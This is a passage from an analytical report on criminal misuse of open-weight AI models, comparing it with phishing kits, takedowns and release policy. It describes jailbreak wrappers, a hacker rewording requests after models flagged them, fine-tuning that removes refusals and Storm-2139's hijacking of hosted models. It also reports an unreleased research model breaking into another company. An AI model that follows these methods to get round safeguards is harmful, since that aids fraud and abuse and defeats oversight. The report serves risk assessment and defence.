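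Moonshot has some influence over those companies too. TechInformed reports that Moonshot's licence requires hosting businesses above a certain size to make a separate agreement with the company. The licence doesn't require this of people who run the model for themselves, and criminals would presumably ignore the licence anyway.

Expensive hardware complicates the claim about speed. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that for a model like Kimi K3, effective access begins only when somebody has both the weights and the means to use them. In Commey's mathematical model, a person gets an ability at min(*T*, *ℓ*), the earlier of when they find an adequate substitute (*T*) and when they can use the released weights (*ℓ*). A well-funded gang may reach *ℓ* a few days after the release, while a beginner with a laptop may take years unless a company hosts the model.

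A developer can also offer hosted access before releasing the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service 11 days before releasing the weights and planned a gap of up to 12 days for K3.1 Pro. A crime that appeared soon after either launch could easily have begun on the hosted version.

High costs also make it less likely that amateurs will adopt the best open-weight models first. Groups that already have money and technical staff are the most able to run them privately. Amateurs can run smaller models at home, as image offenders do, but for the largest ones they depend on hosting companies much as they depend on OpenAI or Anthropic.

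### Tools with mostly lawful users

Few people have an innocent reason to own a fake bank login page, but Moonshot advertises K3.1 Pro for coding, 3D design and financial research. In one demonstration, the model taught a simulated human body to walk for 11 seconds without falling over. AISI notes that open-weight models also let organisations keep their data private and adapt a model to a particular job, and that some safety research is impossible without the weights.

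AI companies train better models for programmers and businesses, and this lawful use pays for improvements that criminals get for free. The tools available to criminals would therefore keep improving even if no criminal ever paid for one. A phishing service has to fund new features from its own profits, which is another reason to expect AI misuse tools to improve faster than phishing kits did.

Criminals can also pass off their requests as lawful work. The hacker in Uren's account told the models that his targets had authorised the attacks as a security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and carried on. Uren concludes that nobody can reliably tell lawful security work from crime without knowing what the user intends. A company that hosts an open-weight model has the same problem.

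Download figures are uninformative for the same reason. A thousand downloads of a phishing kit would suggest that up to a thousand people were thinking about fraud, whereas gpt-oss-120b's three million a month are almost no evidence about crime. Some of the lawful users are also defenders. Even Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can find flaws for a company that wants to fix them as well as for a thief. A model's popularity and its scores on hacking tests therefore don't measure the marginal risk of releasing it.

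### Wrappers and fine-tuned models as kits

The comparison works much better for the products that criminals make from models. A wrapper is a general model with instructions that point it at a few criminal jobs. Those instructions are text that anyone who obtains them can copy, as Simonovich did with two versions of WormGPT. They also go out of date, because jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots seldom last long. A seller who relies on one has to keep repairing the product, as phishing sellers repair their pages. Customers who don't want to do that work themselves have the same reason to subscribe as phishing customers do.

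Switching to a better model improves a wrapper only if the wrapper's instructions still work on the new model. This is more likely with many open-weight models, because their refusals are rare or easy to get past. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request, and K3.1 Pro did not refuse any task in its December tests.

A fine-tuned model is even more like a kit, because it is a file with fixed contents. Its author has to repeat the fine-tuning to use a new model, though that may not be much work. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid some protections developers had built into open-weight models.

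The closest match to a phishing kit is the small add-on that makes an image generator depict a particular victim of child sexual abuse. It has one purpose and no lawful use, and deleting either one from a website does not remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

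## How much would withholding a model slow criminals down?

Developers can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so they have to estimate a model's marginal risk before release. Marginal risk is the harm the model would add to what criminals can already do.

### Estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating how much open models worsen a threat. Researchers first describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. They then establish how common the crime already is and how well existing defences work. Next, they look for evidence that open models make it worse, ask how easily defenders could respond, and state their assumptions.

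An open-weight model may write excellent phishing emails, but their quality is a poor guide to how many more people will lose money. Phishers have had ready-made messages since 1995, and a spam filter may catch an email whether a person or a model wrote it.

Researchers can also compare an open release with a hosted version of the same model. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming the hosted version would be safe, since its safeguards may fail too. Their warning is fair, because criminals have sold wrappers around hosted models since 2023.

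Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. Those studies may still have been right, but they couldn't show on their own that open models had increased the risk. Kapoor and colleagues also made preliminary assessments of two kinds of misuse. They thought open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images made without consent, because anyone could use a model that somebody else had fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and many image models ran on a phone or laptop.

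The assessment of software flaws dates from early 2024 and would need redoing now that GLM-5.3 can turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks. But the method still applies, and its results can differ between people who use the same model for the same crime. For example, a gang with stolen API keys may gain almost nothing from a release that gives a beginner a new ability.

### Commey's model of delay

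Commey starts with how long someone would need to find an adequate substitute for a withheld model. A state agency or organised gang might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, or use a rival developer's release. Each group finds substitutes at a rate *λ* (lambda). The average wait is about 1.05 years at a rate of 0.95 a year, and about 1.43 years at a rate of 0.70.

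The rate *λ* stays constant, so somebody who has searched for a substitute for six months without finding one is no closer than on the first day. The chance of having no substitute after *t* years is e^(−*λt*), where e is about 2.718. Releasing the weights gives everyone the capability at once. If the capability is worth *q* to a group, release adds *q* × e^(−*λt*) to what that group could otherwise expect to have after *t* years.

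Commey applies this to three groups: sophisticated adversaries, who have the means to look for substitutes; defenders, meaning the many organisations and software maintainers who protect systems; and opportunists, who misuse a model only if it is easy to get. With the paper's illustrative rates, the formula gives these results:

| Group | Rate (*λ*) | Added by release after one year | After two years |
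|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 0.39*q* | 0.15*q* |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.50*q* | 0.25*q* |
| Opportunists | Close to 0 | Nearly all of *q* | Nearly all of *q* |

On these figures, withholding a model delays defenders more than the most capable attackers, because the attackers have more ways around the restriction. But the difference is small and depends on assuming that both groups find the model equally useful. Elsewhere in the paper, Commey sets *q* at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, which makes the one-year gains 0.43 and 0.47. The order would reverse if adversaries had a rate of 0.2 and defenders 1.5, because release would then add 0.82*q* for adversaries and 0.22*q* for defenders.

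How much harm or protection a capability produces also depends on how many people use it and how well. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for selected defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they change a lot with the range of assumptions. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of combinations with a narrower range and 32.3% with a wider one.

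In this model, the case for withholding depends heavily on how much harm opportunists would do. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases in the quarter with the lowest assumed opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the highest. How quickly sophisticated adversaries found substitutes made less difference. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of cases in the quarter where they were slowest and 12.9% in the quarter where they were fastest.

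### Adding a market in criminal services

Commey assumes that each group looks for a substitute separately, without forming coalitions or learning from the others. But in phishing, people who can't build a tool rent one from somebody who can. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect the same with AI. They divide potential users into four levels of skill and resources, and argue that the interaction between the levels matters more than any one of them. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A service can also save its customers from having to download a model, as EvilTokens did.

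The following calculation extends Commey's model and does not appear in the paper. Suppose an opportunist can't use a model on their own but can rent a finished tool from a seller, who must find a substitute for the withheld model and package it. If the seller finds substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year and packaging takes three months, the seller must find one in the first nine months for the tool to be on sale within a year. The chance that no tool is on sale by then is e^(−0.95 × 0.75), or about 0.49.

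Release would therefore add about half of *q*, instead of nearly all of it, to what opportunists have after a year. (Packaging the released model would also take three months, so buyers would have the tool well within the year.) After two years, release would add only about 0.19*q*. Withholding still delays buyers more than sellers, because sellers must make a tool before anyone can buy it, but a market removes much of the protection that opportunists' lack of skill seemed to provide.

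The one-year figure changes considerably with the packaging time and the seller's rate. The rates of 0.2 and 2 in this table come from other examples in Commey's paper:

| Packaging time | Seller's rate 0.2 | Seller's rate 0.95 | Seller's rate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82*q* | 0.39*q* | 0.14*q* |
| 1 month | 0.83*q* | 0.42*q* | 0.16*q* |
| 3 months | 0.86*q* | 0.49*q* | 0.22*q* |
| 6 months | 0.90*q* | 0.62*q* | 0.37*q* |
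| 9 months | 0.95*q* | 0.79*q* | 0.61*q* |

A buyer also needs only one of several sellers to have a tool. If five sellers searched independently, each at a rate of 0.95, the chance that none had a tool on sale within a year would fall from 49% to about 3%. But sellers would often find the same substitute at the same time, so the true figure would probably be between the two. A gang with a very good tool may also prefer to keep it, as Rock Phish did, and some sellers take the money and deliver nothing.

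Nobody has measured any of these rates. Commey presents them as illustrations and lists six quantities researchers would need to measure, including how long sophisticated groups take to find a substitute and how much harm comes from people who could not cause it without a free release. The three months for packaging is also an assumption.

The capability lag shows when a substitute exists, not when a particular criminal can use it, so it doesn't measure *λ*. But it does reveal a weakness in Commey's formula, which treats each group's search for a substitute as independent, when a rival's release gives one to many people on the same day, including opportunists. If a rival published an equally good model after six months, withholding the first one would delay everyone able to use the rival's model by only about six months. A rate near zero for opportunists therefore makes sense only if other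 developers withhold their models too.

The rate also depends on the task. EvilTokens' sellers had a substitute for Llama from the start, since they were already using a closed model that could probably have done the same work. If they had needed a model to write browser attacks, they might have had to wait many months for a substitute.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they fine-tuned the model for harm. They assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise, good training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

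The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which reduced refusals almost to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it further in biology and hacking. The hacking training used 264 puzzles from security competitions and gave the model a command line, security software and web access.

This practice made little difference. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from poor time management, trouble using tools and abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge.

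Training made more of a difference in biology. The altered model was generally the most capable of the open-weight models tested, though on most tests another open-weight model scored close to the version OpenAI planned to release. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

OpenAI was assessing its own product, but two features of the test make its conclusion more credible. The researchers had better training methods than almost any criminal. They also didn't fine-tune the rival models in the same way, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

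The test is less informative about criminals who buy kits. It didn't cover fraud, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they judged marginal risk only by test scores, although a model could also add risk by being easier to fine-tune or run. Someone who wants a cheap, private assistant for routine fraud may care much more about convenience than about whether the model outperforms o3 on hacking puzzles.

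Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them being a clear jump, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten models in a row were each 10% more capable than the one before, no single increase would look alarming, but the last model would be about 2.6 times as capable as the one that preceded the first. Less than a year after the gpt-oss test, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack, though on a different network from the one in that test. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative increase has changed what they can safely release.

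### Which attacker should developers test for?

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers describe the attackers they have in mind before they test a model. The description would cover six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. Zhang compares this to medical researchers publishing their analysis plan before a trial, so that they can't choose a convenient interpretation afterwards.

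Current practice is much looser. Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve leading developers as of April 2026 and found that five did not describe who might use their models for cyberattacks. Others used terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. Magic, an AI company, was unusually specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Major developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, had largely not published such descriptions, even though they can't correct a mistake after release.

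These details can change the result of a test. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. A well-funded group searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, because nobody would notice the failures. An intruder on a company's network would probably set off an alarm long before then, and so couldn't make much use of the same model.

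Zhang deals with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, so the attacker attributes would need to be adapted for fraud and to account for what an attacker can buy. A typical buyer of phishing services would score low on technical skill, but a few hundred dollars a month pays for the seller's skill and infrastructure. A developer that tested its model only with beginners working alone would miss what they could do with that help.

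### Defenders without access

Defenders often have fewer ways round a restriction than criminals do. A hospital's security team can't use stolen API keys, and it may not be allowed to send confidential data to an AI company.

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset and collected passwords and other credentials. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, but the safeguards on leading hosted models blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the credentials in the log left the company.

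*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports how supporters of open release interpreted this. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that attackers ignore guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities, and that open models are the fastest way to provide them. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. This marginal-risk argument is a good one for tasks that an available open-weight model does equally well, but it doesn't justify releasing a model that can do more.

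Delangue's company, Hugging Face, depends on open models, but its own account was more cautious. It said the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a suitable model of their own ready before an attack.

The incident shows that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct legitimate work when it is most urgent. One incident can't show how often this happens, and Commey points out that nobody compared GLM-5.2 with other models on the same log. Hugging Face also had staff and hardware that many organisations lack. Commey suggests two alternatives that wouldn't require publishing weights. AI companies could give identified responders emergency access with fewer restrictions, or important organisations could keep a vetted private copy of a model.

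According to Commey's summary, OpenAI investigated the intrusion and found that the main cause was an unreleased research model it was testing with reduced safeguards, not a criminal's agent. The model broke into another company even though its weights were private.

Open release may also help because defenders are varied. The maintainers of a little-known program understand it better than any AI company does and can find flaws that a few selected partners would never look for. In Commey's calculations, open release with safeguards was the best option in 26.8% of cases when these scattered defenders contributed least and in 60.4% when they contributed most. Nobody has measured how much they actually contribute, either.

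### What a release can't undo

A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later, but can't withdraw it after that. This favours waiting for better evidence when nobody knows the rates and the possible harm is severe. Özcan and colleagues add that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. By the time there is clear evidence of serious harm, copies of the model will already be in circulation.

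Tse and colleagues therefore recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because its developer can't monitor users or close their accounts. Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, co-wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The recommendation carries some weight because a stricter standard for open weights is not in Z.ai's commercial interest.

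Opportunists are the other main reason for restriction. They gain the most from a release in Commey's model, and there may be many of them. A developer can publish a model with safeguards that discourage casual misuse, even though experts can remove them. Commey's main example assumes that such safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. The 62% figure may be too high for popular models, since casual users can download versions with the safeguards already removed.

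The argument that withholding a model slows criminals down is strongest for sexual abuse images, which offenders can make alone at home. If developers had kept capable image models behind well-guarded services, most of these offenders would have had no comparable substitute, so this could have delayed many of them. It would have slowed phishing services much less, because their sellers could use closed models and pass on the benefits to customers.

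Companies that sell access to their models protect that revenue by withholding weights, while companies that publish weights can attract users and undercut competitors. Commey notes that neither kind of company bears the full consequences of being wrong.

### A head start for defenders

Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners access first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the company would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

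A head start helps only if defenders put protection in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. Commey gives a formula for the chance of this. The paper's main example assumes that selected defenders take an average of about five months to turn access into working protection, and that adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year. A two-week head start would then succeed about 9% of the time, and a one-year head start about 70%.

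Z.ai's partners may have worked much faster than that. eWeek reports that the company published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects when it announced GLM-5.3, so the search had begun well before the two weeks started. But maintainers still had to fix the flaws, and users had to install the fixes.

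## Can AI misuse kits be shut down as phishing services are?

A developer can't withdraw a model it has published, but criminals who build a service on that model still need customers, payments and somewhere to run it. Investigators have closed phishing services by targeting these. If the persistence claim is right, such closures achieve little because somebody else starts using the surviving kit or model. The best available test of this claim is what happened after investigators disrupted two large phishing services, Tycoon 2FA and Outsider, in 2026.

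### The seizure of Tycoon 2FA

Tycoon 2FA was a session-stealing service that appeared in August 2023. According to Cloudflare's *Threat brief* (2026), many people believe it began as a modified copy of an earlier kit called Dadsec, so Dadsec's code may have outlasted its brand. Microsoft found its sellers on Telegram and Signal, charging $120 for ten days or $350 for a month. Customers got a control panel, fake login pages, ready-made attachments and hosting, but had to send the emails themselves.

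Microsoft's *Defending the gates* attributes about 62% of the phishing attempts the company blocked in mid-2025 to Tycoon, including more than 30 million emails in a single month. But Microsoft's quarterly reports count well over two billion phishing emails a month, and 30 million is about 1% of that, so the 62% must refer to a narrower category that Microsoft doesn't define. Tycoon was still very large for a phishing service. Microsoft links it to about 96,000 victims, whereas RaccoonO365 is known to have stolen about 5,000 logins.

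On 4 March 2026, Microsoft used a court order from New York to seize 330 domains that held Tycoon's control panels and fake login pages. Authorities in six European countries seized other infrastructure, and Cloudflare took down parts that American courts couldn't reach. CyberScoop's *Global coalition dismantles Tycoon 2FA phishing kit* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Health-ISAC also sued the alleged creator and four unnamed associates. Microsoft believes the creator lives in Pakistan. Neither account mentions an arrest. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* argues that seizing infrastructure is often the best option when police can't make arrests.

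Tycoon did not collapse at once. The table combines Microsoft's spring figures with those in its third-quarter report, *Email threat landscape* (2026). The March and April figures are calculated from the percentage changes Microsoft published.

| Period | Phishing messages linked to Tycoon |
|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 15.1 million a month on average |
| February 2026 | 8.9 million |
| March (seizure on the 4th) | About 7.6 million |
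| April | About 5.9 million |
| May | 1.5 million |
| June | 1.2 million |
| July | About 21,000 |

Microsoft reports that volume fell 92% by June, but it measures this from the average for late 2025. Volume had already dropped 41% before the seizure, for reasons Microsoft doesn't give. From its February level, volume fell 87% by June and 99.8% by July.

The delay suggests that losing the domains was not enough to stop the service. Tycoon's operators registered new ones, more than 40% of them under Russia's .ru ending. But they had lost Cloudflare's services, which had made their pages harder for security companies to scan. Customers had little reason to keep paying $350 a month for pages that defenders could now find more easily, and many may not have renewed. The real fall in July may also have been smaller than the measured one, since Microsoft could miss Tycoon's code once somebody had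 changed it enough.

### Did Tycoon's customers stop or move?

Selena Larson of Proofpoint, a security company that supported the operation, told CyberScoop that customers might buy a less effective kit or quit crime. Nobody has tracked individual customers to find out what they did.

The total number of phishing emails is a poor substitute for that evidence. Microsoft detected 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026, 7.6 billion in the second and 7.3 billion in the third. At its late-2025 average, Tycoon would have accounted for only about 45 million emails a quarter, so its decline can explain at most 6% of the drop between the first two quarters. In September, with Tycoon almost gone, Microsoft detected nearly 3 billion phishing emails, 41% more than in August.

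A narrower and more useful measure is the number of attacks using phishing sites that make visitors pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to prove that they are human. Tycoon's pages did this, which kept automated scanners out, and in December 2025 Tycoon accounted for 76% of such sites. Microsoft found that these attacks fell from nearly 12 million in March to 2.2 million in June, and concluded that Tycoon's customers had not moved to replacements on anything like their former scale.

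But attacks that didn't use Tycoon also fell. Tycoon's share of these sites went from 41% in March to 12% in June. If its share of the attacks was similar, the other attacks dropped from about 7 million to under 2 million. Rivals clearly had not absorbed Tycoon's customers by June, but the seizure can't fully explain the decline. Attacks of this type rose again in the third quarter.

Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2026) says that much of Tycoon's business moved elsewhere. It found more activity from Mamba 2FA, EvilProxy, Sneaky 2FA and Whisper 2FA, often with tools that Tycoon had used. According to SecurityWeek, Barracuda's count of attacks from Tycoon and three rivals rose from roughly 20 million to more than 23 million after the seizure. But Barracuda published its findings in mid-April, before the steepest part of Tycoon's fall. Some customers probably switched in the first few weeks,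 but these figures don't cover what the rest did in May and June.

Some criminals may have changed their method instead of their supplier. Barracuda found a device-code phishing campaign that reused parts of Tycoon's code, including its unusual padding of motivational comments. At the end of June, Microsoft also recorded nearly ten times as many fraudulent calls over Teams, its workplace chat and calling service, as in mid-2025. But that growth began long before the seizure, and a phone call takes far more work than an email.

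Attempts at business email compromise, a fraud that Tycoon's customers often went on to commit, were at their usual level in May and June. Many of these frauds don't need a phishing page. On 1 June, someone used a simple script and Amazon's email service to reach more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. The emails contained no malicious links and only asked for a reply.

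Tycoon's code survived the service's seizure because affiliates had made their own copies, but crime using that code shrank to a small fraction of its former size. By the test set out at the start, the persistence claim largely fails for Tycoon as a service. The claim is better supported for phishing in general, because criminals had so many other ways to continue.

### Outsider after its takedown

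Outsider specialised in text messages that imitated organisations such as banks, postal services and toll operators. Group-IB found more than 100,000 of its pages between December 2025 and May 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* that Google sued the group on 12 June and the FBI announced a joint operation the next day. Investigators took the main administration servers, an online shop, about $100,000 from payment wallets and thousands of domains. The operator, known as ChenLun, has since deleted the Telegram channel used to sell the kit.

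Yet Outsider survived, though probably as a much smaller operation. By September Group-IB had found more than 700 new domains connected to it, compared with over 10,000 before the disruption. If the earlier domains appeared over six months, the rate had been about 1,700 a month. Mascellino says that 700 new pages appeared within a month of the disruption, which would mean a fall of about 60%. If the new domains appeared over the whole summer, the fall was nearly 85%.

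Group-IB concluded that affiliates were still using the kit. More than 230 people, roughly one in twenty of the Telegram channel's subscribers, had bought it, and some may have had enough of the code to carry on without ChenLun. It is too early to call the takedown a failure, although Tycoon was still sending two-thirds as many messages in April as in February, and some researchers thought it had fully recovered.

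### Where investigators can intervene

Investigators can go after a service's domains, hosting, payments, messaging channels or operators, but each approach has limits. Domains are cheap to replace, and a seller who loses a Telegram channel can open another. Arrests are harder to recover from, but operators often live where foreign police can't reach them. Police did, however, arrest the developer of the phishing service RaccoonO365.

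A phishing service can depend on its hosting company even when its software is free. CloudSEK's *Tracking BigBear 2.0 Evilginx2 Phishing Campaign* describes a service built on Evilginx, a session-stealing tool that anyone can download. IntelFusions' *Phishing service switches off security keys to beat MFA* (2026) reports that BigBear's control panel held 4,148 stolen sessions and that the service had used 42 rented servers, nearly all from one company. Nobody can withdraw Evilginx, but that hosting company could have shut down most of BigBear. The operator seems to have understood this risk and deleted 26 of the servers after late July.

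Suppliers that serve many criminals are especially good targets. RedVDS rented out cheap virtual computers that Tycoon's customers used to run their campaigns. Microsoft says RedVDS has lost more than 95% of its infrastructure since a disruption in January 2026. Microsoft's *The hidden network* (2026) describes how the company and its partners disrupted a Chinese-language marketplace for phishing tools and infrastructure in October.

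Pressure on sellers can also drive away customers. Tycoon's operator refused to sell to Microsoft's investigators without an introduction from a trusted intermediary. The requirement protects a seller from undercover buyers but presumably also shuts out beginners who don't know anyone in the trade.

Investigators have some of the same options against AI misuse kits, depending on where the model runs:

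| What investigators can target | Phishing service | AI kit on a hosted model | AI kit on open weights | Private copy of a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Yes, since victims must reach the pages | Only if the seller uses a website | Only if the seller uses a website | No |
| Hosting or computing | Yes | Yes, the seller's server | Yes, if the seller rents it | Only if the user rents it |
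| Payments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually none |
| Messaging channels | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Arrests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a crime leads to the user |
| Access to the model | Not applicable | Yes, through the AI company | Only if another company hosts it | No |

An AI kit is usually harder to find than a phishing service. Every phishing email with a link gives defenders an address to investigate, but a chatbot sold over Telegram only has to be visible to its customers. EvilTokens was easier to disrupt than most AI kits because it also needed phishing pages, which investigators could seize without taking action against its models.

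Most sellers of criminal chatbots, however, have few resources for recovering from a shutdown. WormGPT's creator closed it after a reporter identified him, even though nothing had been seized, but imitators continued to operate.

### Storm-2139 and stolen access to hosted models

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes an action against a group that sold access to hosted models, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139. The group collected customers' login credentials exposed in public sources, used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and altered what the services would do. It then resold access with detailed instructions for making illicit material, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

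The group was organised much like a phishing business. Some members created the tools, others adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users made the images. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and the court let the company seize a website essential to the operation. In 2025, Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

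The lawsuit caused panic in the group. Members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and some published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame one another. One email claimed that the group's software had more than 3,500 users, though Microsoft did not confirm this.

Microsoft considers the operation an effective disruption and a powerful deterrent. That may be true, but it published no figures comparable to its monthly counts for Tycoon, so outsiders can't tell how many users gave up. Those who wanted sexual images could have turned to open-weight image models, which no AI company could take away.

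When a misuse kit reaches a hosted model through stolen credentials, the AI company can block them, an option investigators don't have with phishing. But the seller can look for others as long as the company's customers keep exposing them, and loses little money when an account is blocked because the seller doesn't pay for the computing. Closing accounts therefore works best together with action against the seller and better protection of customers' credentials.

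### What remains after people download the weights

No one can disable an open-weight model on a criminal's own computer. The model runs without contacting its developer, and users could remove any licence check a developer added to the software, as pirates did with 16Shop. Casper and colleagues discuss locking a model to approved hardware or encrypting it so that it works only with the developer's help. But users couldn't run such a model independently, so it would not be open-weight in the usual sense. The encryption methods they describe also work only on models with tens of millions of parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's size.

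Investigators can still act against anyone who sells the model as a service, because a seller needs to reach customers and collect money whether the model is open or closed. A fraud service with hundreds of customers is therefore exposed in much the same way as Tycoon was. There is no such service to close when someone works alone to make sexual abuse images.

Model-sharing sites can still remove models made for crime. Tse and colleagues see distribution platforms and the companies that run the models as the main remaining places to check customers' identities and monitor use. But they note that people often upload altered versions without the original restrictions on use.

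The sites also struggle to recognise what people upload. Researchers can sometimes infer from a model's weights which older model it came from, but Casper and colleagues say that mapping a site such as Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons. Developers can hide an identifying mark in the weights, but fine-tuning, merging or compressing the model may erase it. Even if the sites could identify every upload, they would miss files that criminals exchange privately.

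Intervening through computing providers works better for large models such as Kimi K3 than for small ones that run on a home computer. A company that hosts a large model can look for suspicious requests. A company that only rents out chips usually sees much less of what customers do with them, but it can verify customers' identities and close accounts after complaints.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge from training data

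Because developers have little control over models after release, researchers are trying to make them less useful to criminals before they are released. One approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Fine-tuning can easily undo a model's refusals because the model still has the underlying knowledge, but if the model never learned that knowledge, an attacker has to train it in.

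The best results so far are in biology. Casper and colleagues describe several experiments in which filtering sharply reduced models' knowledge of biological threats. Some filtered models resisted thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, each a small adjustment to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Tse and colleagues say that the studies they reviewed found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

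Filtering data doesn't always work. Wallace and colleagues found it ineffective in gpt-oss. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to explain why results differ.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' model knew little about biological threats but could answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. An attacker would have to find the right document first, and a model that knows nothing about the subject may be worse at finding it. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

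Filtering training data works better for rare technical knowledge, which tends to appear in specialised documents that a filter can recognise, than for persuasive writing. A model can learn to write a convincing phishing email from ordinary invoices, reminders and office correspondence, and removing all of those would ruin the model for lawful work. Removing only known phishing emails wouldn't help much, because the model could still write a polite request for payment and the phisher could add the false bank details.

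The experiments fit this reasoning. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can provide lasting protection when it covers whole fields of science or engineering. It has been much less effective at controlling general behaviour, such as toxic language or willingness to answer harmful requests, and has failed for some very narrow scientific topics.

It is still unclear how well filtering can limit hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. K3.1 Pro remained very good at hacking after Moonshot's cut, which is not encouraging. Developers of image generators can remove abuse images and pornography from the training data. But offenders already fine-tune models on small sets of photographs, so they may be able to restore some of what the developers removed.

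### Training models to resist tampering

Developers can also train a finished model so that harmful fine-tuning has less effect. Some methods try to make the model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, while others simulate attacks during training and reward the model for resisting them. Researchers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples.

Those defences look much weaker when other people test them. According to Casper and colleagues, the best have withstood independent testing for only several hundred steps. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought back knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned but apparently still held. Stronger defences also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

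Even several thousand steps may not be much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack might take minutes and cost tens of dollars, though the attacker would also need suitable training data. These requirements might deter someone who only wants to try a model at home, but not a seller who expects hundreds of paying customers.

A newer idea is to confine dangerous abilities to separate parts of a model during training and leave those parts out of the public release. Tse and colleagues say researchers have shown this only at small scale.

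Few developers report using any of these defences. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten widely downloaded text models, each from a different organisation and most released in 2025. Six developers mentioned filtering or otherwise selecting data for safety, but none mentioned training against tampering. Only OpenAI reported testing what harmful fine-tuning could do to its model. The researchers also looked at image and video models commonly used for deepfakes, and only the developers of FLUX and Wan mentioned choosing training data for safety. Developers may have taken precautions without reporting them, but outsiders cannot judge those.

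### A framework for release decisions

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 tells developers to decide about release on the assumption that somebody will remove a model's safeguards. They should test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could make. They should also consider who could use it, where people might run it, and how well society could withstand the harm. The framework then sorts models into three zones:

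| Zone | Judgement | Recommended decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even after harmful changes to the model | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of public feedback |
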